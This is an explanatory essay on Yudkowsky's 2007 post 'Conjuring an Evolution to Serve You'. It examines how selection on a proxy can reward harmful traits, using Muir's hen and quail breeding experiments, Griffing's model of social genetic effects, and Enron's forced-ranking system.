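# "Conjuring an Evolution to Serve You": why selection yields what it selects for

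## What the 2007 post argues

*Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* is a short essay about artificial selection, the practice of breeding from the candidates that do best on some measurement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posted it on 19 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. He wrote it for people who want to use an evolutionary process, whether on farm animals, employees or computer programs. He warns that such a process favours whatever raises the measured score, so the people who chose the measurement may get something they never wanted.

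The essay is one of several posts on evolution from that month. It came directly after *The Simple Math of Everything*, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Conjuring an Evolution to Serve You*, a 2011 notice that reopened the essay for discussion. Yudkowsky took his main comparison, between research on poultry breeding and the fall of Enron, the American energy-trading company, from a GreyThumb.blog entry that he quoted at length.

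He calls natural selection "Azathoth" and "the blind idiot god". Both names come from the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft, in which Azathoth is a mindless deity of enormous power. They fit because natural selection has produced very intricate things without foresight or aims. Genes whose effects lead to more copies of themselves become more common. To "conjure" Azathoth is to set up a selection process and hope that it produces the desired result.

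### The argument about proxies

In the post's version of the hen story, poultry breeders before 1995 bred each generation from the hens that laid the most eggs, or from those hens' parents. Some of the top layers may have succeeded by pecking and dominating other hens rather than by being better at producing eggs. Their descendants had to have their beaks clipped or be caged individually to keep them from pecking each other to death. When researchers instead bred from the best groups of hens, survival and egg output rose steeply within six generations.

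Yudkowsky does not set out the general argument in steps, but it has four:

1. Selection favours whatever raises a candidate's score on the selection criterion, the measurement that decides which candidates the breeder keeps or breeds from.
2. The score is a proxy, something the breeder measures in place of what they want. One hen's eggs stand in for the output of the farm.
3. Some heritable traits raise the score and harm the goal.
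4. Selection therefore spreads those traits.

A hen becomes a parent by laying more eggs than other hens, either by laying more herself or by making her neighbours lay less. So a trait can spread while the average egg count stays the same or falls. Two readers came near this point in the comments. One wrote that in artificial evolution people get exactly what their fitness function rewards, even when they don't know what that is. Another replied that the breeders had not got even that. They had asked for eggs, and would have got more by applying the same measurement to groups. The second reader was right, because what a breeder rewards depends on both the measurement and the unit of selection, meaning the animal, family or group that the breeder keeps or discards as a whole.

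People can rely on a proxy without being foolish. A cockerel lays no eggs, so breeders had to judge him by his daughters, and a single hen's eggs are easy to count.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that some heritable traits raise the score and harm the goal. This isn't logically guaranteed, because the traits have to exist in the population or arise in it, and they have to raise the score enough to compete with the traits the breeder was hoping for. Yudkowsky mentions a case where breeding for individual output went well. Milk per cow in the United States doubled between 1905 and 1965, and has doubled again since. A commenter argued that hens are unusual because they live packed into very small cages, and that breeders of cows, apples and wheat typically ignore effects between individuals and still see yields climb every year.

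This doesn't change the form of the argument, but it narrows the cases it applies to. Harmful traits are a serious danger where a candidate has an easy way to score well that does nothing for the goal. Harming a neighbour is only one such way. Another commenter told of a Swedish researcher who tried to raise wheat yields by planting the biggest kernels, and who after five generations had stalks bearing six giant kernels each. The story has no source, but the mechanism is plausible enough, and it doesn't involve plants harming each other. Yudkowsky is also cautious, writing that breeding from the best layer "may" produce the most dominant hen.

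### An evolution, and not the one that made butterflies

Besides its argument about hens, the post makes one about how much a selection process can achieve. People look at a butterfly, credit "evolution" with the design, and conclude that evolution would be good to employ. Yudkowsky objects that this treats evolution as either present or absent. It also starts from a flattering sample, since natural selection produced tapeworms too.

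He argues that there are many separate evolutions rather than a single Evolution that people can put to work. Selection favours foxes that catch rabbits and rabbits that escape foxes, so the two processes work against each other. Someone who starts a breeding programme gets "an evolution, with characteristics and strength that depend on your exact conjuration". It has its own criterion, population and number of generations, and ten generations of mild selection are not equivalent to 3.85 billion years of evolution. The record of natural selection is therefore poor evidence about what a particular programme will produce.

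The two arguments support each other, although Yudkowsky does not draw the connection. A short breeding programme has little time to build complex traits, so it mostly spreads traits that are already in the flock or that a small change can supply. Pecking harder is probably such a trait, but a more efficient way of turning feed into eggs may not be.

### Selection for and selection of

In ordinary speech, "selecting for eggs" describes what the breeder intends. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the phrase a stricter sense in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, and we can use it to state the post's thesis exactly. As Sober (2008) restates the definitions in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that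 lack it, whatever the reason.

Sober's illustration is a toy that sorts balls. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes it as having four platforms with holes that get narrower on each level down. Balls of several sizes and colours start on the highest platform. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these also happen to be the green ones. There was selection for smallness, because size determined which balls got through, but only selection of greenness, because a small red ball would also have dropped and a large green one would have stuck.

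The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that natural selection could favour one of two traits that always occur together. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that the question is about causes and that experiments can answer it. For example, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Biologists could stop the pumping but keep the noise, then muffle the noise but keep the pumping, and compare how the animals fare. A poultry breeder could run a similar test by clipping every hen's beak and checking whether the best layers still lay the most eggs.

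In these terms, the thesis is that a breeding programme selects for whatever causes high scores under the conditions of measurement, regardless of what the breeder intends. In the post's story, pecking helped a hen reach the top of the egg count, so it was not a side effect like the green colour, which had no part in getting any ball to the bottom.

The difference affects how a breeder can get rid of a trait. Some unwanted traits spread only because they are linked to useful ones. Sober mentions genes that have two effects at once, and harmful genes that sit close to a favoured gene on the same chromosome. A breeder who can separate such a trait from the useful one loses nothing by discarding it. But a breeder who discards the peckers loses some of the best scores, and as long as the criterion stays the same, any pecking that reappears will again have an advantage. To get rid of pecking for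 good, the breeder has to change the measurement, the unit of selection or the cages.

Selection for a trait can also occur without a visible result. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, discusses another of Sober's examples, a population of two types. Type A is more vulnerable to disease and type B to predators, and the two dangers balance, so both types survive equally well. Disease and predators are both selecting among the animals, but neither type becomes more common. A flat egg count could hide a similar balance, with better laying raising the count and worse pecking lowering it.

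Luque objects that the toy example only filters, whereas living things also copy themselves. He offers a game in which nothing dies. In each generation, a blue ball makes two copies of itself and a red ball makes one. Starting from one ball of each colour, five rounds give 243 blue balls and 32 red, so the blue share rises from a half to 88 per cent. Breeding also compounds, so a heritable trait that lets its owner leave slightly more offspring does not need many generations to become normal in the flock.

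### Goodhart's law

Many readers today would see the hen story as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people want once they use it as a target. Yudkowsky's post does not mention the law, but by March 2010 a commenter on the post *The Importance of Goodhart's Law* had linked to Yudkowsky's post.

The hen story adds a mechanism to Goodhart's law. If most of the difference between good and bad layers in an unselected flock comes from health and metabolism, a single hen's egg count is a fair guide to what she would contribute to a farm. Each round of breeding from the top scorers makes every heritable cause of a high count more common, including pecking. As more of the variation in the count comes to depend on who pecks whom, the count becomes a worse guide to the farm's output. This happens even though the hens don't know about the target,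 whereas people usually invoke Goodhart's law for employees or officials who know the target and adjust their behaviour to it.

### The flour beetles

Selecting groups, as the hen story alone might suggest breeders should do, can also give an ugly result. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, which Yudkowsky posted earlier the same month, describes one such case.

Before 1966 a number of biologists, Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee among them, believed that predators hold back their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Groups that showed restraint would outlast groups that did not. The difficulty is that when some foxes have fewer cubs, the cubs of unrestrained foxes eat the spared rabbits. Yudkowsky gives the condition under which restraint can spread:

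C / B < F<sub>ST</sub>

Here C is the fitness an animal loses by holding back, B is the fitness its neighbours gain, and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between an animal and a neighbour who benefits. The condition is hard to meet. He cites a simulation in which restraint lowers an animal's fitness by 3 per cent, wholly restrained groups are twice as fit as wholly selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and newcomers from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Both types persist under these conditions, but the selfish type takes over completely if groups have 50 members or restraint lowers fitness by 6 per cent.

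The conditions for group selection are rare in nature, but an experimenter can impose them in the laboratory. The biologist Michael J. Wade did this with flour beetles by repeatedly propagating the populations with the fewest adults. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the populations Wade had selected for small size averaged 20 beetles, while those he had selected for large size averaged 178. As Yudkowsky tells it, the adults in the small populations ate eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than evolving restraint. The 2014 paper also reports more cannibalism where Wade selected for small groups and less where he selected for large ones.

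Wade's results were more mixed than that account suggests. On average, adults in the small-population lines were no more cannibalistic than unselected controls. Some lines did eat more of their young than the controls, but others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs, and Wade's measurements don't clearly support the preference for female larvae. A few lines ended up fairly close to what the group selectionists had expected, at least in the number of eggs they laid. This mixture supports Yudkowsky's larger point better than uniform cannibalism would have, because eating larvae, developing slowly and laying fewer eggs all reduce the number of adults, which was all that Wade selected on.

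## The hen experiments and what they show

William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University in Indiana, bred hens by keeping or discarding whole groups, as Wade had done with beetles. American egg farms housed hens in shared cages, where they pecked one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. Muir wanted hens that could live together with their beaks intact.

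### Breeding from whole families

Muir began in 1982 with White Leghorn chickens. The daughters of each cockerel shared a cage, nine birds at first and later twelve, so cage mates were half-sisters. After the first generation, he left the hens' beaks intact. He also kept the lights bright, whereas commercial farms dim them to reduce pecking. He judged each family on how long its hens survived and how many eggs they laid, and bred from either the whole family or none of it.

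Yudkowsky's post reports that between the second and sixth generations, average survival rose from 160 to 348 days and egg mass from 5.3 to 13.3 kg per bird. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) gives slightly different figures of 169 to 348 days and 5.1 to 13.4 kg. Annual mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent. Eggs per hen housed, an average over every hen that entered a cage, including those that died, rose from 91 to 237.

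Most of those extra eggs came from hens living longer because they were not killing each other. Survival doubled, while the laying rate of living hens rose by just under a third, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hen-days, and was still improving by 4 per cent a generation. If Muir's hens had lived 348 days but kept laying at the old rate, each would have produced about 180 eggs, so longer survival alone accounts for well over half of the improvement.

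Muir also kept an unselected control line in single cages. Its annual mortality in the sixth generation was 9.1 per cent, so the group-selected hens died in shared cages about as often as unselected hens did alone. This suggests that few of the group-selected hens were dying from pecking. But the control hens lived alone, so we can't tell from them how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages over the same years. Most of the improvement in survival occurred by the third generation, and changes in housing or handling could have caused some of it.

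### Three lines side by side

In the seventh generation, Muir and James Craig, a poultry researcher, put hens into single cages and 12-bird cages at 17 weeks of age, with untrimmed beaks and full light. The hens came from the group-selected line, the unselected control line, and a commercial line from the breeding company Dekalb. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) review the results in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*.

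| Line | How it was bred | Dead by 58 weeks in 12-bird cages | Rank for laying in single cages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-selected | Whole families, in shared cages | 20% | Second |
| Control | At random | 54% | Third |
| Commercial | By a company, on production in single cages | 89% | First |

In single cages, no hen died of cannibalism, and the commercial hens laid best. In shared cages, nearly nine in ten of the commercial hens died, and the group-selected hens laid more than either of the other lines. A farmer choosing hens by their records in single cages would therefore have picked the commercial line, despite its losses when the hens lived together.

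Comparing the control with the group-selected line is the fairest test of Muir's method, since both came from the same stock and lived in the same cages at the same time. The difference of 34 percentage points is large, though smaller than the 59-point fall Muir recorded between the second and sixth generations. But there was only one line of each kind, so chance genetic changes in a small breeding population could account for part of any difference.

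Group selection may have had benefits beyond reducing pecking. Muir, Cheng and Croney also cite a test in which fewer group-selected hens than control or commercial hens died of heat in shared cages.

### What the commercial line stands for

The post's argument depends on a line bred from the best individual layers in shared cages, where a hen could rank higher by suppressing her neighbours' laying. Neither the 1996 abstracts nor a 1998 review by Muir and Craig describes such a line. The commercial line stands in for individual selection, but it has a different breeding history.

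All three lines came from Dekalb hens. The control descended from an early sample of the company's stock, and Muir and Craig obtained the commercial hens from a second sample about twenty years later. Muir, Cheng and Croney explain that between the two samples, the company selected hens for their production in single-bird cages. It used an index that combined a hen's own record with those of her relatives, so the label "individual selection" is slightly inexact.

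In Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, Muir explains why breeders used single cages. When several hens share a cage, nobody can tell which of them laid an egg. Breeding companies wanted individual records, so they redesigned their testing facilities to give each hen her own cage. As a result, the environment of selection, where breeders measured their candidates, no longer matched the environment where the birds' descendants would lay eggs.

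A hen caged alone can't take a neighbour's food or delay a neighbour's laying, so pecking adds no eggs to her count. Because the company neither measured nor rewarded pecking, the mechanism in the post can't explain why the commercial hens killed each other so often.

If the difference was not chance, something else must have made the line more dangerous. Genes that raise a hen's own output may also make her more likely to peck other hens harmfully. In Sober's terms, there would then have been selection *of* harmful pecking but not selection *for* it, as with the green balls in his toy. Alternatively, single cages may have removed a check on killing. A family of killers has poor egg records when its members live together, but can have excellent ones when they live in separate cages. Beak trimming on farms would have hidden the results from the company. Muir and Craig's comparison of three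 lines can't separate the two explanations.

The popular retellings leave this history out. Yudkowsky presents individual cages as a remedy for the hens' violence, whereas Muir says breeders originally tested the hens in them. In his introduction to the interview, Wilson describes an experiment in which Muir bred from the most productive hen in each nine-bird cage, produced a strain of "psychopaths" and saw egg production plummet, while a parallel line bred from the best cages raised production by 160 per cent. That figure matches Muir's rise from 91 to 237 eggs, but the line bred from the most productive hens does not appear in the 1996 abstracts. It would also have been hard to breed, for a reason Muir gives later in the interview, though he did not correct Wilson's description.

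Wilson's photograph of three ragged survivors probably shows commercial hens. In a similar set of pictures in the 2014 review, the birds representing individual selection are from the Dekalb line.

Muir's later summary adds to the confusion. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write that Muir and Craig "directly compared individual versus group selection", starting from the same base population, and that survival deteriorated under individual selection. This could be a loose account of the three-line test, since the commercial and group-selected hens did share Dekalb ancestors, although the wording more naturally suggests that Muir bred both lines himself. Without a record from the 1990s of an individually selected line bred by Muir, the first reading seems more likely to me.

 

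Comparing the two programmes can't isolate the effect of the unit of selection, because they differed in other ways too. Muir judged families in shared cages and counted survival as well as eggs, while the company judged hens that lived alone, mainly on production. The gap between 20 and 89 per cent reflects all of these differences together. The comparison also doesn't show whether breeding from the best layer in every shared cage would have lowered a flock's output, or how quickly.

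*Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* (Durham, 2009), a US Department of Agriculture news article, states that deaths from aggression and cannibalism in one commercial line rose about tenfold over more than twenty years of selection. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* (2024) repeats the figure and names the line as Dekalb XL. But 89 per cent is only about 1.6 times the control's 54 per cent, so the tenfold rise must rest on another measurement or a narrower count of deaths. Muir did describe a tenfold difference in 1994, but it was between the commercial line and his group-selected line, not a change in the commercial line over time. He told a reporter for the Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* that after about 30 weeks, 40 per cent of the commercial birds had died, compared with 4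 per cent of his own.

### Selection under competition

Better evidence for the post's mechanism comes from older experiments on hens that breeders had selected for eggs under competition. In 1972 Lowry and Abplanalp compared a line of White Leghorns selected mainly for egg number with a control line that had split from it in 1958 and bred at random for ten generations since. They put four hungry hens from each line in a pen with a food trough that only some of them could reach at once, and ranked the birds by how long each ate. The selected line ranked higher in all 20 pens. Its hens were about the same size as the controls, so they did not win by being heavier.

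Lowry and Abplanalp had reported related evidence in 1970, and Craig and others found in 1975 that selection for egg production under competition could make hens more dominant. Muir had seen something similar in flour beetles as a graduate student. He told Wilson that when he selected beetles for survival in groups with little food, they evolved to grow fast, pupate first and eat the slower pupae.

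A hen's social rank could affect her egg count by changing when she starts to lay. James and Foenander (1961), in *Social behaviour studies on domestic animals. I. Hens in laying cages*, tested neighbouring hens in pairs to find their social ranks. Low rank delayed the start of laying but did not seem to reduce the rate of laying afterwards. Counting eggs over only the first few months would therefore give dominant hens a larger advantage than counting for longer. In the 1972 experiment, the selected hens did mature 12 days earlier than the controls.

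Those hens also laid 18 more eggs by 1 January, and their eggs were heavier. So selection increased both dominance and output. These experiments support the claim that competition can reward dominance, but they don't show the collapse in production that Wilson describes.

### Aggression or misdirected feeding

"Mean chickens", the phrase in the blog entry that Yudkowsky quotes, implies that the hens were killing each other in fights over rank. The behavioural evidence is less clear, though some of it fits this account. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages: behavioral responses*, watched the same three lines in their home cages. In the 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens threatened and fought each other less than the controls did, and the commercial hens did so the most.

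Contests between pairs of birds gave a different result. Group-selected and control hens did not differ, but group-selected males were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them. Muir had selected for hens that survived and laid well among their half-sisters, and this did not produce birds that were gentle in every situation. In most other behaviour that Craig and Muir recorded, the group-selected hens resembled the controls. The commercial hens often differed from both, including in tests of fearfulness.

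Hens establish rank with pecks to the head and comb, according to *The Impact of Probiotic Bacillus subtilis on Injurious Behavior in Laying Hens* (2022), but cannibalism may have a separate cause. Ian Duncan, a researcher at the University of Guelph in Ontario, told the Christian Science Monitor that the pecking was less aggression than "a feeding mechanism gone wrong", in which caged hens mistake their companions for food. *Comparison of Changes in the Plumage and Body Condition* (2021) attributes a similar view to scientists who study animal behaviour. It also notes that hens peck each other more when they eat pellets, perhaps because they finish quickly and still have an urge to forage.

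Duncan's explanation would make the commercial line easier to understand. Bédère, Hérault and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic architecture of backfat thickness in laying hens*, found that genes for laying a greater mass of eggs tended to go with genes for eating more. If selection in single cages produced hens with a stronger drive to feed, and that drive also led them to peck each other more, the line could have become deadlier even if pecking benefited none of them. This is a conjecture, and Bédère and colleagues studied a different breed late in its laying life. Still, the possibility makes "aggressive" a risky name for what the company bred, and "injurious pecking" is safer because it describes the damage without assuming a motive.

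### How breeders select now

Breeding companies have since changed what they measure. By 2016 Muir thought most poultry breeders used some form of multilevel selection, which gives weight to a group's performance as well as an individual's. The WATTAgNet trade article *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* describes companies placing groups of each cockerel's offspring on several farms with different housing. Many breeders also use genomic selection, which predicts an animal's merit from its DNA (*Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs*, 2025). This lets them choose among young birds before they have laid an egg.

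Single cages are still in use. Bédère and colleagues report that the French company Novogen breeds one line of Rhode Island Reds for survival and behaviour as well as eggs and body weight, as is done with most commercial lines. The hens live in group cages or on the floor from 17 weeks. After a first round of selection at 64 weeks, the chosen birds move to individual cages until they are 90 weeks old, so that staff can record each hen's performance and inseminate her artificially.

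*Selection of hens on laying eggs in a cage-free system*, by Bécot, Bédère and Le Roy, describes electronic nests that read a tag on each hen and match her to her egg, so hens no longer have to be tested alone. The paper cites a study of 272 hens that estimated the genetic correlation between eggs laid in cages and eggs laid in such nests. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same genetic differences governed both. The estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 in the first two months of laying, but only from 0.22 to 0.44 at peak production. The sample was small, and the number of eggs counted in nests also depends on whether a hen chooses to use them, but the estimates suggest that the best layers in cages may not be the best in a barn.

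Pecking remains hard to record because someone has to see it happen. Researchers often score feather damage instead, according to *Comparison of linear mixed models for genetic feather score analysis* (2025). Feather damage is another proxy, and an awkward one, because a hen's bare back mostly reflects the behavior of the hens around her.

Crossbreeding causes a further difficulty, because most farm hens are crosses between separately bred lines. Muir, Cheng and Croney report that when a breeder crossed Muir's group-selected hens with a commercial line, the offspring resembled the commercial parent in mortality and aggression. A company might therefore have to select both parent lines for living in groups, or test the crosses themselves.

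Cameras may help with some of this. Many hens in Europe now live in large cage-free flocks, where they sometimes crowd into dense piles and smother. Osorio-Gallardo, van Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour*, fitted 1,441 crossbred Dekalb White hens with small backpacks that carried printed markers, and filmed them for nine days in pens of about 120. Fewer than half of the hens joined any of the 115 recorded piles. Genetic differences accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in whether a hen ever joined a pile, and the researchers predict that selection could reduce piling by 21 to 42 per cent.

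## When choosing the best individuals lowers the group's output

Suppose a quiet hen lays 250 eggs a year if her cage mates leave her alone. A bully lays 270, but her pecking reduces the output of each of her eight cage mates by 10 eggs. Replacing one hen in a quiet cage with a bully adds 20 eggs and removes 80, so the cage's total falls by 60. The bully still lays 30 more eggs than each cage mate, because she starts 20 ahead and her own pecking doesn't reduce her output. This gap stays at 30 however many bullies a mixed cage holds. A breeder who takes the best layer from each mixed cage therefore picks a bully every time, and once the whole flock consists of bullies, each hen lays 270 − 80 = 190 eggs.

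Ten eggs of the bully's 30-egg lead come only from her pecking, which makes her cage mates lay less. A hen that pecked just as hard without laying any extra would still beat her cage mates by 10. If the breeder ranked that hen against a large flock, pecking would gain her almost nothing, because she would have harmed only eight of her many rivals. The bully would still come out ahead in the flock, but by about 20 eggs.

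A breeder who kept or discarded whole cages could get the opposite result from the same egg counts, because each bully lowers her cage's total by 60 eggs.

### Griffing's model

In 1967 the geneticist Bruce Griffing published a general model of such cases. Each animal has a direct effect on its own performance and a social effect on the performance of each group mate. In a group of n animals:

score = own direct effect + sum of the n − 1 mates' social effects + non-heritable effects

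An animal's own social effect is missing from its score. It turns up in the scores of its mates, so the animal's total heritable contribution is

T = D + (n − 1)S

where D is its direct effect and S its social effect. Compared with a quiet hen, a bully has a D of +20 and an S of −10, so her T is 20 − 80 = −60.

The textbook chapter *Associative Effects* works through a group of four unrelated animals from a population whose average score is 20.

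| Animal | Direct effect | Social effect on each mate | Total contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9 | −4 | −3 | 33 |
| 2 | +5 | −1 | +2 | 26 |
| 3 | −6 | +2 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | −8 | +3 | +1 | 9 |

Breeding from the two highest scorers gives offspring with an expected average of 19.5, slightly worse than before. Breeding from the two lowest gives 20.5. The best pair is animals 2 and 4, which have the highest total contributions and give 21.5. Animal 1 gets 4 points of its score from its groupmates, while the harm it does lowers only their scores.

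For a whole population of unrelated group mates, the expected change per generation when a breeder picks the best individual scorers is

(i / σ<sub>P</sub>) × [Var(D) + (n − 1) Cov(D, S)]

Here i measures how strictly the breeder selects, and σ<sub>P</sub> is the standard deviation of the scores. Var(D), the direct variance, is the amount of genetic variation in direct effects, and can't be negative. Cov(D, S), the direct-social covariance, is negative if animals with good genes for their own performance tend to have bad genes for their mates' performance. The covariance counts once for every mate, and the group's output falls when this total is negative and larger in magnitude than the direct variance.

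In a big group, choosing the best individuals could lower the group's output even if an individual's success is only weakly linked to the harm it does to its groupmates. But the harm to each mate may shrink as the group grows. For example, an animal that eats a fixed amount from a shared trough takes less from each of 15 mates than from each of three.

The formula doesn't include the variance of the social effects. Hens may differ enormously in how much they hurt their neighbours, but a breeder who picks individuals from groups of unrelated hens uses those differences only where they correlate with direct effects.

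This helps clarify the exchange under *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* about whether breeders get "exactly" what their fitness function selects for. When group mates are unrelated, selection on individual scores always raises the average direct effect. The breeder of bullies gets hens with a better direct effect, 270 eggs against 250, but each hen now lives with eight other bullies. The reader who denied that breeders get what they select for added that they could even have ended up with fewer eggs if the hens had found enough "negative-sum tricks". In Griffing's terms, a trick is negative-sum if it lowers the combined output of the n − 1 group mates by more than it raises the output of the animal that uses it.

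### The quail experiments

Muir tested the model on Japanese quail, which fight and sometimes cannibalise each other in cages. Muir and colleagues give estimates for body weight at 43 days in cages of 16 birds. The direct variance was 24.6 and the direct-social covariance −1.2, so the bracket in the formula comes to

24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 24.6 − 18 = 6.6

A breeder who ignored social effects would expect progress in proportion to 24.6, and would get about a quarter of it.

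The answer is positive only after a statistical correction. Muir's 2005 estimates were 33.7 for the direct variance and −5.5 for the covariance, which give 33.7 − 82.5 = −48.8, a steep fall in weight. Muir and colleagues later adjusted them because cage mates also affect each other in ways that aren't genetic, and ignoring those effects inflates the genetic estimates. They took the size of the adjustment from earlier work instead of measuring it in the quail. With the direct variance at 24.6, any covariance below −1.64 would make the prediction negative again.

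Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, describe a selection experiment that Muir reported in 2005. He estimated the genetic effects from two generations of quail, then bred one line from the birds with the best estimated total contributions and another from the birds with the best estimated direct effects. After six generations, the first line was significantly heavier and its mortality had fallen slightly. The line bred on direct effects had lost a little weight, though not significantly, and its mortality had risen.

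In one line of the 2013 experiment by Muir and colleagues, all 16 birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other line each bird in a cage had a different father. The birds had intact beaks, and each cage got one meal a day in a trough about 15 centimetres long. The researchers ranked the birds in both lines with the same standard estimate of breeding value, and they recorded a weight of zero for any bird that died before it was weighed. They hatched a new batch every three weeks.

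Over 18 rounds, weight rose by 1.30 grams a round in the family cages. In the mixed cages it rose by 0.13 grams a round, which is indistinguishable from no change. In the later rounds, 6.6 per cent of the birds in family cages died, compared with 8.5 per cent in the mixed cages.

Housing makes this much difference because a bird among relatives lives with genes like its own. In the invented flock, a bully caged with half-sisters has on average two more bullies for company than a quiet hen does. They cost her 20 eggs, which cancels her advantage, so selection on individual egg counts no longer favours bullying. Among full sisters it would favour quiet hens. The general formula replaces the bracket with

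r Var(T) + (1 − r) [Var(D) + (n − 1) Cov(D, S)]

where r is the relatedness of group mates and Var(T) the variance of their total contributions. For the quail, Var(T) is 222.6, most of it from social effects. Half-siblings have an r of 0.25, which raises the result from 6.6 to 60.6. The scores also spread out more, so the expected progress is about eight times as fast, not nine. The breeding estimate widened the gap further, since it drew on relatives' records and therefore gave some weight to the whole cage when relatives shared one.

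Neither experiment produced a clear decline. Ignoring social effects left the birds at roughly their starting weight, a milder failure than breeding killers. Other experiments give stronger evidence of a reversal. Ellen and colleagues report that in Wade's flour beetles, individual selection for larger populations made the next generation's populations smaller. *Associative Effects* reports that when Charles Goodnight selected individual mustard plants for leaf area, their offspring had smaller leaves, but Ellen and colleagues say only that leaf area did not respond.

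### How often the best individuals are a bad choice

Ellen and colleagues also calculated how selection would change survival in laying hens that kill each other, using published genetic estimates and assuming equally strict selection throughout. If a breeder picked the longest-lived individuals from cages of unrelated hens, crossbred hens would lose 8.1 days of life per generation, but purebred hens would gain 9.7.

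The difference comes from the covariance, which was negative in the crossbreds and positive in the purebreds. Housing half-sisters together would eliminate the crossbreds' loss, and housing full sisters together would turn it into a gain of 8.1 days. Selecting whole cages of unrelated hens would help both types, by 10.5 days in the crossbreds and 9.6 in the purebreds. For the purebreds, selecting groups would be no better than selecting individuals. These gains and losses are predictions, but the crossbreds' loss is the more relevant figure because most hens on farms are crosses.

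The correlation between direct and social effects follows no regular pattern across species. Ellen and colleagues list a correlation of 0.69 for the growth of feedlot cattle, meaning that genes for fast growth tended to help pen mates grow too. The correlation is close to zero for daily weight gain in pigs, and about −0.9 for the trunk diameter of eucalyptus trees, as one would expect if big trees shade their neighbours.

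This supports the commenter who thought hens were a special case, although wheat, one of the counterexamples, is doubtful. Crop plants compete for light, water and nutrients, and in a 1963 barley experiment the varieties that yielded well in mixed plots did worse when each grew in its own plot. But plant breeders often compare plots of genetically identical plants, and a plot's yield includes the effects its plants have on each other. An evolutionary biologist made a similar point in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, naming small-plot trials as a form of group selection. Some of the steady rise in crop yields may therefore be due to group selection.

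Selecting groups produces slower progress than selecting individuals when social effects are weak. *Associative Effects* calculates that with no social effects, choosing the best groups of five unrelated animals gives 45 per cent of the progress of choosing individuals, and choosing groups of 25 gives 20 per cent. Keeping whole families also leads to inbreeding. Breeders can compromise by scoring each animal on a mixture of its own performance and its group's. For the quail, Muir and colleagues found that giving the group about a fifth of full weight would achieve nearly as much as pure group selection, provided that the cage mates were at least half-siblings.

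A breeder can keep the candidates in single cages, as poultry companies prefer, and judge them by the performance of relatives that live together. Ellen and colleagues bred hens this way for six generations, mostly for longer survival. In the three generations where they also bred a line for short survival, the two lines' survival differed by 26 to 29 days. Compared with unselected hens, the line bred for longer survival lived 13 days longer in the first generation and 19 days longer in the sixth, but 12 days less in the fifth.

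### Enron's ranking system

Yudkowsky applies the hen story to Enron, which he says fired the bottom 10 per cent of its employees each year and gave the top performers huge raises. According to the GreyThumb entry he quotes, traders gamed their numbers and one another, so Enron got "mean chickens" and productivity fell.

The 10 per cent figure is probably wrong for Enron. Greenwald's *Rank And Fire* (2001) described the system in Time magazine six months before the company went bankrupt. Managers met twice a year and placed 15 per cent of staff in the lowest of five categories. Those employees lost their bonuses and had six months to improve or leave. Later accounts disagree with this and with each other. Boing Boing's *Documentary Enron* (2005) says the company fired 10 to 15 per cent a year, while an Auburn University case study from the Center for Ethical Organizational Cultures says it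 forced out 20 per cent every six months. The business magazine strategy+business gives 10 per cent as the figure for General Electric and lists Enron among the companies with similar policies.

Managers also judged employees on more than trading profits. As many as 25 managers sat in a room and argued over each name, using self-assessments and reviews from colleagues and clients. An employee who had lost his place told Greenwald that the outcome depended on "who is in the room fighting for you". Such a system rewards having allies, as well as making money or undermining the next desk.

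GreyThumb's causal story is a guess that the gaming "probably" included gaming fellow traders, and it gives no figures for the fall in productivity. The writer Peter Turchin is more confident. In *Selfish Genes Made Me Do It! (Part I)*, he says that traders locked their computers before going to the bathroom in case a neighbour stole their ideas, and he concludes that this competition led to fraud. He also repeats the story that Skilling's favourite book was Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, but a commenter traced that story to a single newspaper article.

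The ranking may well have damaged cooperation, but it can't explain the collapse by itself. Greenwald reports that about a fifth of American companies used similar ratings by 2001, including Microsoft and Ford, and they did not fail as Enron did. Skilling, who went to prison for his part in the fraud, ran the ranking system rather than competing under it.

Forced ranking shares one feature with the most extreme cases in the animal research. Ellen and colleagues point out that when two animals fight, one wins and one loses, so no amount of breeding can raise the average number of wins. Similarly, Enron's ratings had to put 15 per cent of employees at the bottom, however well everyone worked.

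### Selection or incentives

One commenter saw no need for evolutionary theory to explain what happened at Enron. He said traders cheated because cheating paid, and the false profits cost Enron rather than the trader. He asked whether everyone who picks a bad incentive scheme thinks he is conjuring an evolution. Another reader replied that Skilling had set a selection criterion and the employees had supplied the changes by finding the easiest way to look more productive.

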